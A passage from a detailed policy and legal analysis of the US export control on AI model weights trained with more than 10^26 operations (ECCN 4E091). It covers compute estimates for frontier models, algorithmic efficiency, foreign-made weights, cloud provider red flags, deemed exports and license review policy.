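| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (still in training) | 5.2 × 10^25 | High-precision |
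| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low-precision |

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had the highest training compute figure of any model released before 2025, at half the threshold. So the entry probably covered no released model when BIS created it in January 2025.

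The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is much less certain than the one for Grok-3. The group started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model which it thought took 1 to 4 × 10^25 operations to train, and reasoned that Opus 4 must have taken more. It put the likely range at 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and the threshold falls well inside that range.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could also have fallen on either side of the threshold. Its estimated training compute is about a seventh of Grok-3's, yet Epoch AI also grouped the two as "next-generation" models when it discussed the likely scale of Opus 4. Another eight models had no compute figure: OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, and the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. The test would therefore have caught at least one model in the first half of 2025, plausibly two, and possibly several more.

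Much of this uncertainty comes from how outsiders estimate training operations when a developer does not disclose the details. The group used models whose training operations it knew to fit a curve relating operations to scores on each benchmark. It then used these curves to estimate how many operations another model's scores would normally require, and took the median across benchmarks. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put GPT-4.5 anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

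The method's errors are also likely to be overestimates. If a developer finds a more efficient way to train, its model scores well, and the method gives too high an estimate of the computation used. DeepSeek-V2, from a Chinese company known for efficient training, took 1.0 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method gave 4.6 × 10^24. Epoch AI did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because progress in algorithms would probably have made the estimate too high.

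A statement from the developer can sometimes settle the question. The group's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, ran from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. In March, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, relayed a statement from Anthropic that it was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.

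Neither of the two models above the threshold needed a license in practice. Grok-3 came out three months before exporters had to comply, and Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May, nine days after BIS said it would not enforce the rule.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

The best evidence for 2026 comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December, two weeks after BIS removed the entry, he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

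This makes the lower part of the range for Claude Opus 4 more plausible, although that model came out in 2025 and Kaplan counted 2026 releases. It also means that if BIS had enforced the control throughout 2026, Anthropic could probably have exported the weights of several of the year's leading models without a license.

The figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong that links to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. BIS also counted later training. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs from chip numbers and prices, took Kaplan's "most" to leave room for exceptions. He thought Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could well have passed 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it.

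Nesov had previously guessed that Anthropic first trained the Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers, using about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. He now thinks it used more like 25,000 chips working with 16-bit numbers, which they process half as fast. Half the chips at half the speed gives a quarter of the operations, or about 7.5 × 10^25. Because of one sentence from the developer, an experienced estimator moved the whole series from three times the threshold to somewhat below it.

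Some of the Claude models under 10^26 operations might still have exceeded that threshold on BIS's count because of the synthetic data rule. Nesov speculated that Opus 4.8 had learned partly from a larger Anthropic model. If unpublished text from that model made up more than 10% of Opus 4.8's training data, and the larger model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, Opus 4.8 could have been controlled no matter how little training it had received itself. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

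### How fast a fixed threshold loosens

Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms rather than more computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that better algorithms reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold each year.

They first needed a single scale for models that had taken different tests. A weak model scores zero on a hard benchmark and a strong one scores near 100% on an easy one, so most benchmarks can compare only models of roughly similar ability. Ho and colleagues assumed that every model has one capability number, C, and every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

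score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as models get better. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many models had scores on several of the same benchmarks, so all the benchmarks could be placed on one scale.

They then related capability to training operations, F, using a natural logarithm:

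C = k ln F + b

The number k measures how much capability a developer gains from more operations without changing its methods, and b measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family had the same training recipe but differed in scale, so differences in capability came mostly from the number of operations. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the operations adds about 0.39 units of capability.

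With k fixed, they could calculate b for other models. Among models at the frontier it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in operations is therefore

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, matching the capability of a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would have taken about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and about 3.6 × 10^24 when BIS removed the entry, 22 months after creating it. After two years, it would take about 2.8 × 10^24. A developer staying just under 10^26 operations at that point could train a model as good as one that would have needed 3.6 × 10^27 at the start.

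The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k differed between the families. The full range was from no gain to a fiftyfold gain per year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (low end) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 4× (central estimate using Llama 2) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 6× (overall central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
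| 20× (central estimate using Llama 3.1) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 50× (high end) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

A separate experiment points to a lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than doubled each year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would still take about 2.8 × 10^25 operations two years later.

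The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*), so an experiment at 10^19 operations could miss much of the gain at 10^26. Patel and Han also looked only at pre-training and used fairly easy benchmarks. Ho and colleagues could not settle the question either, because their formula assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale and they had too little data to test this.

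If Patel and Han are right that most of the gain came from data, that was a particular problem for 4E091, which did not count operations spent on curating data. A developer could have used a lot of computation to filter its data, trained a better model on the result, and reported no more operations than before.

This would matter little if BIS had wanted to control only the most advanced models of the day. BIS expected controls on models behind the frontier to achieve little, so it had some reason to let the controlled level of capability rise. But the threshold then had to track the number of operations used to train frontier models. Kaplan's statement suggests that in 2026 the threshold was too high even for that purpose, since some frontier models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

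### Capability that training operations do not measure

Better algorithms partly explain why two models with similar training totals can differ so much. Reinforcement learning also contributes, because it can greatly improve a model's reasoning without changing what the model learned in pre-training.

Kaplan's article has data on this. It uses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training, so a lower number is better. It compares loss with scores on an index that Anthropic compiles from many capability tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the article, gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

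| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored far higher on the index. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. The index scores come from tests run under different settings, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between GPT-4o and o1 is large.

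*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a rough measure of the improvement from GPT-4o to o1, scoring them at 1.77 and 2.28. With k at 0.168, a developer would have needed about 20 times as many operations to gain that much capability from more operations alone, and between 13 and 70 times as many with the values of k from the individual Llama families. BIS did count the operations used in reinforcement learning, so a very large amount of it could have pushed a model over the threshold. But if OpenAI's reinforcement learning used much less than 20 times the operations of the original training, a count of operations would have missed most of the improvement.

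Distillation has a similar effect because the student model benefits from the operations used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate for this reason. The synthetic data rule in 4E091 handled this better than a plain count of operations would have, though not completely.

A model can also do better if it uses more computation when someone runs it. It may write out thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. BIS did not count these operations. On the estimates above, Claude Opus 4 was over the threshold and took more than four times the training operations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When allowed more reasoning, 3.7 Sonnet almost matched it. Ho and colleagues gave Opus 4 a score of 2.26 with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, and gave 3.7 Sonnet a score of 2.22 with up to 64,000.

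The same rule also restricted the chips a thief would need to run a stolen reasoning model. But running a model takes far less compute than training one, and even a demanding task may not need many chips.

### Open models and the exclusion for closed ones

BIS said in January 2025 that it knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Epoch AI's estimates, that was still true in the middle of the year. The largest published model on the list was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25. Even if Meta had published Llama 4 Behemoth, which it was still training, that model would have been only slightly over half the threshold. DeepSeek's open reasoning model R1 appeared within a week of the diffusion rule and drew worldwide attention, but DeepSeek had no model among the 33.

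By late 2026 open models had become much more capable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone could download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security patches that had not yet reached users. BIS had cited offensive hacking as one of the dangers of models above 10^26.

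That does not show that GLM 5.3 took more than 10^26 operations to train, because after two years of better methods a capable model could easily have taken fewer. The same problem affects the exclusion for closed models that were behind the best published one. A stronger open model raised the limit only if matching it with published methods took more operations. If open models improved because their developers had published better methods, the limit might not have changed.

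Kaplan's figures illustrate what an exporter would have faced. Suppose the best open model was as good as a Claude model that took 6 × 10^25 operations. If published methods were as efficient as Anthropic's, matching the open model with them would also have taken 6 × 10^25, and the exclusion would have had no effect. If Anthropic's unpublished methods were three times as efficient, matching it with published methods would have taken 1.8 × 10^26, and the control would not have applied to any closed model trained with fewer operations than that. An exporter would have needed to know how far public research was behind the leading companies, which those companies have good reason to keep secret.

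### Whether to use a compute threshold at all

People who defend compute thresholds mostly see them as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before it begins, a regulator can check the total against chips and time, and a high threshold spares nearly everyone else the paperwork. Epoch AI also calls training compute a useful proxy for capability in its projections of how many models would pass various thresholds, citing the link between compute and benchmark scores. Kaplan himself still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company cannot train a leading model with very little compute, whatever methods it uses.

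Critics answer that the link holds only on average, and best among models of the same period and type. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the critics on where to set the threshold. A filter can catch some harmless models, because closer review will clear them, but it is not much use if it misses the dangerous ones. A lower threshold misses fewer models but gives the regulator far more to examine. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risks", and at least 33 models had probably reached that by mid-2025, compared with two at 10^26.

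The filter argument also fits 4E091 less well than it fits a reporting rule. Under Executive Order 14110, a company whose model passed 10^26 operations only had to report on it, and officials could then judge the danger. Under 4E091, the same threshold determined whether an export needed a license. Apart from the exclusions for what was already public, no test of a model itself could exempt it from the control or extend the control to a dangerous model below the threshold.

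Some critics see a problem beyond export law. backslashN called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large chip clusters, because developers outside those clusters might soon have enough computation to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it. That is a fair defense of monitoring computation, but it supports a fixed threshold only until methods improve again.

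Alternatives to the test also have problems. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, he also argued that a company could change its measured loss by altering its training or the format of the evaluation, and that a limit on loss might push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Radar Digital reported an estimate by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, but measures of capability had not sped up to match.

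Anthropic would rather combine tests of what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building the next model. Outside evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. These measures are much closer to what BIS was worried about than a count of operations is. But most of them require a finished model, and BIS chose its measure partly so that companies could plan before training. Benchmark scores also depend on how much computation the tester lets the model use, so a regulator would have to specify that too.

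BIS had said that it would consider better measures, but it never revised the figure, which was still 10^26 when it removed the entry.

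## Weights trained abroad or on rented computers

A model over the threshold needed a license only if its weights were subject to the EAR. Weights trained in the United States always were, wherever someone later sent them. Weights that a foreign company trained in its own country would ordinarily have been outside US export law, but BIS brought most of them under the EAR with a new foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l).

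A foreign direct product rule applies US export law to an item made abroad using US-controlled technology, software or equipment. Each rule has two parts, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). The "product scope" defines which items the rule covers and how they must have been made. The second part concerns where the item is going, what it is for or who will use it.

BIS justified the new rule by saying that foreign developers were training, or planned to train, advanced models on chips made directly with US technology. It argued that the danger from weights in the wrong hands applied "with equal force" wherever the training took place. The rule also closed a gap in the coverage of American companies, since weights that a Californian developer trained in its own data center in Norway would also be foreign-made.

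### The test for foreign-made weights

The product scope had three conditions:

1. The weights met the description in ECCN 4E091.
2. A complete plant, or a "major component" of a plant, located outside the United States had produced them.
3. That plant or component was itself subject to the EAR and was a chip, server or similar item listed in either 3A090 or 4A090, or in the ".z" paragraphs of seven other entries (3A001, 4A003, 4A004, 4A005, 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992).

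The first condition carried over everything in the entry's notes, so published weights and the other excluded models were outside this rule as well.

The second condition is unusual because it applies the word "plant," which normally means a factory, to a data center. In the older foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, § 734.9(h), the plant might be a chip factory in Taiwan and the product a chip. For weights, BIS wrote that chips, servers and other electronic equipment would count as major components of a plant, so the weights were treated as the data center's product.

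The comparison has some basis, since a training run uses expensive equipment for weeks or months and produces something the owner can store and ship. But computers also produce films, weather forecasts and drug designs, and the chips involved do not usually bring those under US export law. BIS limited the new rule to 4E091 items, though its reasoning about plants and products would fit many other kinds of computer output. The weights did not have to contain anything American. Even if a developer had written all its own code and collected all its own data, the rule would still have applied because of the equipment.

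### How the chips came under US law

The third condition depended on the status of the chips. Entry 3A090 covers the advanced chips that go into 4A090 computers. The ".z" paragraphs cover products, such as encryption equipment, that had another entry but also reach the performance levels for advanced chips.

A chip made in Taiwan could be subject to the EAR because of the older rule in § 734.9(h). That rule covers an advanced chip if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. US technology therefore helped to make the chip, and the chip was then used to produce the weights. The nationality of the chip's designer did not matter, so a European chip could also be covered if its maker had used the listed US software.

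Until January 2025, the destination part of the chip rule mainly covered chips bound for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with exceptions for some close partners. BIS extended it worldwide in the diffusion rule. Without that change, many foreign-made chips in allied countries would have been outside the EAR, and so would the weights trained on them. BIS kept the worldwide scope for chips when it removed 4E091 in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

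The list of equipment was also broader than the new worldwide license requirement for chips, which applied to the faster chips in paragraph (a) of 3A090. The rule for weights referred to all of 3A090, including the slower chips in paragraph (b). A company in an allied country could have bought the slower chips without a license and then found that US law covered the model it trained on them.

BIS set no minimum share of training that had to take place on listed equipment for the control to apply. Even if only a tenth of the chips in a cluster were subject to the EAR, those chips had still helped to produce the weights, and the text did not clearly exempt the weights. The text also did not address foreign-made chips that had reached an allied country before BIS widened the chip rule. A developer could have argued that such chips had never become subject to the EAR, at least if they had not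 passed through the United States.

The destination scope for weights was "any location worldwide". The chip rule applied only if someone had "knowledge" of where the chip was going. BIS left that condition out for weights, probably because the rule covered every destination.

### Fine-tuning and quantization

A note to the rule covered foreign-made weights that someone had trained further or modified, such as by fine-tuning or quantization. BIS explained that using unlisted equipment for the further training would not change whether the weights were subject to the EAR. If a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on listed chips in Norway, and a customer in Japan fine-tuned it on older, unlisted computers, the customer's version would still have been subject to the EAR.

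The note did not address the reverse order, in which a developer pre-trains a model on unlisted equipment and then fine-tunes it on a few listed chips. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the listed chips arguably produced the final version, and it was safer to assume that the rule applied. This case would have been rare if BIS was right that nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips.

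Distillation is a harder case. A student model has its own weights, which are not a modified copy of the teacher's. If a developer trained the student entirely on unlisted equipment, the rule probably did not cover it, even if the synthetic data rule put its training compute above 10^26 operations.

### A developer in Norway and one in Abu Dhabi

Suppose two companies, one in Oslo and one in Abu Dhabi, each train a model in their own country on a 50,000-chip cluster like the one in the earlier examples. A factory in Taiwan made the chips for an American designer, using US software. Each chip has a total processing performance of 16,000, and 4,800 is enough on its own to put a chip in paragraph (a) of 3A090. Training each model for 70 days at 40% utilization takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Neither company publishes its weights, and no published model is good enough to exclude theirs from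 4E091.

In the Norwegian case, the weights meet the description in 4E091 and were trained on a cluster outside the United States. The cluster's chips are subject to the EAR because BIS had extended the chip rule to countries such as Norway. US law therefore covers the weights, even though no American took part in the training.

That did not by itself mean the company needed a license, a point BIS made in the preamble. The license requirement applied only when weights moved or changed hands. The Oslo company could have kept using the model in its own data center. Copying the file to its Stockholm office would have been a reexport, for which it could have used License Exception AIA if the storage was secure enough. Selling a copy to a Swiss company would have required a license, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial.

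US law applies to weights trained in Abu Dhabi for the same reasons, except that the older version of the chip rule already covered the chips, because the United Arab Emirates is in Country Group D:4. The outcome differs because the Emirates were not a listed destination. If the company wanted to share its weights with another Emirati company or send them to its own office in Paris, it needed a license and could expect a refusal. But it could have sent the same file to an unrelated French company with a secure facility under License Exception AIA, because the exception depended on where the recipient had its headquarters.

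An Abu Dhabi developer might not have been able to train a 4E091 model. Its cluster would have slightly exceeded the standard national chip quota, and an approved data center there would have needed BIS's permission for the training.

The rule also seems to have contained a drafting error. For license reviews, § 734.9(l) referred to § 742.6(b)(10), the policy for chips, which presumed approval for countries like the Emirates until they reached their quotas. But those quotas measured processing power, which a weights file does not have. The preamble put the review policy for weights in § 742.6(b)(14) and also applied it to foreign-made weights.

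### Red flag 28

Many developers rent computers through "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), in which a cloud provider supplies the chips and the customer runs its own software on them. For clusters abroad, renting instead of owning made no difference under the foreign direct product rule, because the rule depended on the equipment used. Weights trained on a cluster rented in the United States were US-made, so sending them out of the country was an export.

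BIS worried that cloud providers would help customers train weights that then left the country without a license, so it added red flag 28 to its "Know Your Customer" guidance in supplement no. 3 to part 732. A red flag is a sign that a transaction may end in a violation, and a company that notices one should find out more before going ahead.

Red flag 28 applied when a provider supplied computing services to help train a 4E091 model for a customer with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, outside the listed destinations. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a license as required or tell the customer to get one before exporting. BIS did not tell providers to refuse the work, and the red flag included no further step if the customer answered no. But BIS encouraged providers in the preamble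 to do more to find out where the weights would go.

To know whether the warning applied, a provider had to find out who ultimately owned its customer, which is a fairly ordinary check, and whether the model would reach 10^26 operations, which was harder. The provider knew how many chips the customer had rented and for how long, but not necessarily what training the customer had done elsewhere or whether it was using another model's data. If a customer rented 25,000 of the example chips for 60 days from each of two providers, each provider would have seen about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, and neither could have told from its own records that the total was over the threshold. A short fine-tuning job could also trigger the warning if the model was already large enough.

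### When the customer was a US subsidiary

BIS was most concerned about a domestic case. Suppose the San Jose subsidiary of an Indian company rents a cluster in Virginia and trains a 4E091 model. When the training ends, the provider transfers the weights to San Jose. This transfer is not an export and needs no license, because the weights have not left the United States. But the subsidiary can then send them to its parent in India almost immediately, which does require a license.

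BIS saw a "substantial risk" that this would happen and that the provider would have aided and abetted the violation. The EAR prohibit helping someone else violate them, and their definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. A company can also be held to have known facts that it deliberately avoided learning. After red flag 28, a provider that asked no questions would have found it harder to argue that it did not know where the weights might go.

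King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes the red flag as a warning to US cloud providers about US subsidiaries of foreign companies, which follows BIS's explanation in the preamble. The text of the red flag was broader. It did not mention where the provider or customer was located, so it would also have covered a customer in India that rented the cluster directly.

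Providers abroad faced a stricter rule if they had received their chips under License Exception AIA. Before the first shipment, the owner of the chips had to certify that, without BIS's permission, it would not use them to provide IaaS for training 4E091 models for customers from outside the listed destinations. The Abu Dhabi developer therefore could not have rented a Norwegian cluster containing such chips unless BIS had given permission. A provider in Virginia could have rented the developer a cluster after asking about exports, although the developer would still have needed a license to bring the weights to Abu Dhabi. The rules probably differ because BIS can attach conditions to chips when they are exported, and the chips in Virginia were never exported.

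### Criticism of the rule's reach

ArentFox Schiff warned that red flag 28 could become a "vast expansion of the EAR" to AI training services sold inside the United States to subsidiaries of foreign companies. The firm thought the extent of the expansion would depend on the incoming Trump administration.

BIS's earlier position gives this criticism some weight. The agency concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud companies had built their businesses on the understanding that renting out a computer was not an export.

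BIS did not answer the criticism directly, but its explanation of the red flag contains a reply. The violation would have been the unlicensed export of the weights, and the provider would have been liable for helping with it. On this view, the rental itself was still not an export, and the 2009 opinion stood. That is a reasonable legal answer, but it would have done little to reassure providers, which could have been liable for what a domestic customer later did with its own file. ArentFox Schiff's description therefore seems too strong as a statement of the law but fair as a prediction of how much checking cloud companies would have had to do.

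## When a license was needed and when it would be refused

Section 742.6(a)(13) required a license for every export, reexport and in-country transfer of weights that met the description in 4E091 and were subject to the EAR, regardless of destination. Unless it could use License Exception AIA, an American developer needed a license to send a weights file to Canada, even to its own office in Toronto, just as it did to send one to China. A company needed no license to pass weights to another company inside the United States.

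BIS expected to allow many exports to partner countries but still required a license for them. BIS explained that a worldwide requirement let it attach conditions to low-risk exports. For weights, the main conditions were the security measures that came with the license exception. If exports to Canada had needed no authorization, BIS would have had no exception to attach those measures to.

A license for weights would normally have lasted four years. In the same rule, BIS cut the usual period to one year for advanced chips, but the provision, as AGORA reproduces it, does not cover weights.

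The separate anti-terrorism control on Iran, Syria and North Korea rarely added anything to this requirement. The EAR's other restrictions on exports to particular companies and for particular uses still applied. A company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face extra license requirements, still faced those requirements if its headquarters were in Germany.

### Foreign employees and visitors

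The requirement also covered deemed exports, which are releases to foreign persons inside the United States. Under the EAR, these count as exports to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. For most technology, that country determines whether the release needs a license. Weights needed a license for every country, so a release to a visiting British researcher required one, as did a release to a visiting Chinese researcher. The deemed export rules do not apply to green card holders, refugees or others with protected status, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

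AI companies employ many foreign engineers, and without an exemption a developer would have needed licenses for a good part of its own staff. BIS therefore exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of any nationality if their company, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered in a listed destination. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American developer could have worked with the weights in California without a license, but would have needed one to take a copy to Shanghai.

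The exemption relied on an existing definition in § 734.20(d)(2). Under BIS's *Activities that are not deemed reexports*, a permanent and regular employee is someone whom the company employs for at least a year, or a contract worker who meets several conditions. The contract worker must

- have a long-term relationship with the company and work at its facilities or wherever it assigns them,
- work under the company's direction, full time and for no one else, and
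- sign a promise not to disclose its confidential information.

A foreign intern on a three-month contract, a visiting professor or a consultant with two clients would not have qualified for the exemption. The preamble, which BIS published with the regulation to explain it, described the exemption more loosely, as one for "persons employed by" these companies. That description would cover an intern, but the regulation's narrower wording determined who qualified.

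The exemption also applied only to the requirement in § 742.6(a)(13), not to the anti-terrorism control. As worded, the rules therefore still required a developer to get a license before giving controlled weights to an Iranian, Syrian or North Korean employee without a green card or protected status. This may be the only situation in which the anti-terrorism control made a practical difference.

Companies from outside the listed destinations did not get the exemption. A Swiss company with a laboratory in Seattle, for example, would have needed a license before giving an Indian engineer there a copy of the weights.

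The same problem could arise abroad, because the EAR generally treat a release of technology by a company outside the United States to someone from a third country as a "deemed reexport". The Abu Dhabi developer in the earlier example could have given its weights to an Emirati engineer in its own office, but giving them to an Indian engineer there was potentially a deemed reexport to India.

Older provisions in § 734.20 offered a way around this. BIS does not count a release as a deemed reexport if the company is allowed to have the technology, the recipient is a permanent and regular employee, the release happens in a country where the company operates, and the company has effective procedures against diversion. The company must also meet one of several further conditions. One option is to screen the employee for substantive contacts with countries in Country Group D:5, keep the screening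 records for at least five years, and have the employee sign a nondisclosure agreement. If the Indian engineer traveled regularly to China or kept a home there, BIS would presume a risk of diversion. So the Abu Dhabi developer could probably have employed foreign engineers on the model, but with much more paperwork than a developer in Oslo.

### Why access through an API was not restricted

API users never receive the weights, so their access did not require a license. BIS intended this result, and focused on the physical location of weights and large chip clusters so that people around the world could keep using even the most advanced models.

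BIS took the same position in its guidelines for approved data centers. According to the text in AGORA, an operator could offer API access to models and rent out computers for inference (running an already trained model). BIS would prohibit either activity only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

A developer that provides access through an API keeps its safeguards in place and can cut off a customer. It is therefore sensible to distinguish access from possession, as long as the safeguards work. A customer who can get past them can obtain much of the same help with a weapon or a cyberattack without having the weights.

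Foreign developers could also have used API access to build competing models. A developer in Mumbai could have trained its own model on an American model's answers, and no one would have needed a license under 4E091 for the answers. The synthetic data rule applied only afterwards, when it could have put the new model over the threshold. The developer could have used the new model in Mumbai, but if it had trained the model on listed chips, it would have needed a license to send the weights anywhere else.

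### The presumption of denial

Under § 742.6(b)(14), a presumption of denial applied to license applications if the end user or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed destinations. This covered companies from India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Poland as well as China and Iran. Summaries that limit the presumption to arms-embargoed countries are wrong. The mistake probably comes from confusing the rule for weights with the rule for chips. For chips, BIS presumed denial for Country Group D:5 and Macau, and presumed approval up to a quota for other countries outside the listed destinations. There was no quota for weights.

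A quota would have made little sense for weights, since a company that receives one file can make as many copies as it likes.

The test depended on the end user, so a developer could not have avoided it by selling to an Indian customer through a French reseller. It also depended on the end user's ultimate parent, even through a chain of subsidiaries. Paragraph (b)(14) gave no ownership percentage for identifying that parent. An Emirati fund with a minority stake in a French company would presumably not have counted as its ultimate parent, but the result is less clear for a joint venture owned equally by a French and an Emirati company.

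In the preamble, BIS described a different test, based on the destination of the weights. The table applies both tests to six recipients of weights from an American developer, assuming the developer needed a license.

| Recipient | Regulation (headquarters) | Preamble (destination) |
|---|---|---|
| French company in Paris | No presumption of denial | Presumption of approval |
| Polish company in Warsaw | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
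| Chinese-owned company with its headquarters in Toronto | Presumption of denial | Presumption of approval |
| London office of an Emirati company | Presumption of denial | Presumption of approval |
| Mumbai office of a German company | No presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Shanghai office of an American company | No presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The two tests conflict in the last four cases. The French company and the Mumbai office might not have needed a license, because License Exception AIA was available to both if their storage was secure enough. The exception was not available to the Shanghai office.

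### Inconsistencies in the text

BIS described a different policy one page before the destination test in the preamble, writing that it had decided to apply a presumption of denial to "every license application" for the weights of the most advanced models. Under that policy, BIS would have presumed denial for all six recipients in the table, including the French company. BIS cited § 742.6(a)(12) for this policy, a paragraph that the diffusion rule neither added nor changed. It cited (b)(14) for the destination test, which is the right paragraph but contains the headquarters test.

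Law firms passed these differences on to their clients. ArentFox Schiff reported a presumption of approval for the listed countries and a presumption of denial everywhere else, which is the destination test. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes a presumption of denial without distinguishing between countries. Neither firm mentioned the headquarters test for license reviews. A developer that had read only ArentFox Schiff's summary could have expected approval for the Emirati company's London office, although the regulation presumed denial.

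The regulation was the binding text, and its test also better fits BIS's concern about purchases through foreign subsidiaries. A destination test would have given the Chinese-owned company in Toronto a presumption of approval for weights, which are much easier than chips to pass on to a parent company.

But paragraph (b)(14) set no review policy for end users from listed destinations. BIS had written a presumption of approval for them into the regulation on chips, but for weights it put the presumption only in the preamble. If the French company's storage was not secure enough for the license exception, the developer would have had to apply for a license without knowing from the regulation how BIS would review the application.

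No one could use the license exception to keep weights in China, but if an American company applied for a license to keep them at its Shanghai office, nothing in (b)(14) presumed denial. BIS surely did not intend to make this easier than sending weights to Warsaw. It could still have refused the license, because an applicant is not entitled to one just because denial is not presumed.

Subsidiaries caused another difficulty. Read literally, the regulation presumed denial if either the end user or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed destinations. That would include the German company's Mumbai office if it was a separate Indian company headquartered there. The license exception, however, expressly covered companies whose ultimate parent was in a listed destination. It would be odd for BIS to let such a subsidiary receive weights without a license if it met the security conditions,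 but presume denial if it had to apply for one.

The headquarters test was also hard to apply to deemed exports, where the recipient is a person and so has no headquarters. For a visiting professor, BIS might have looked to the university that employed him, but (b)(14) did not address the point.

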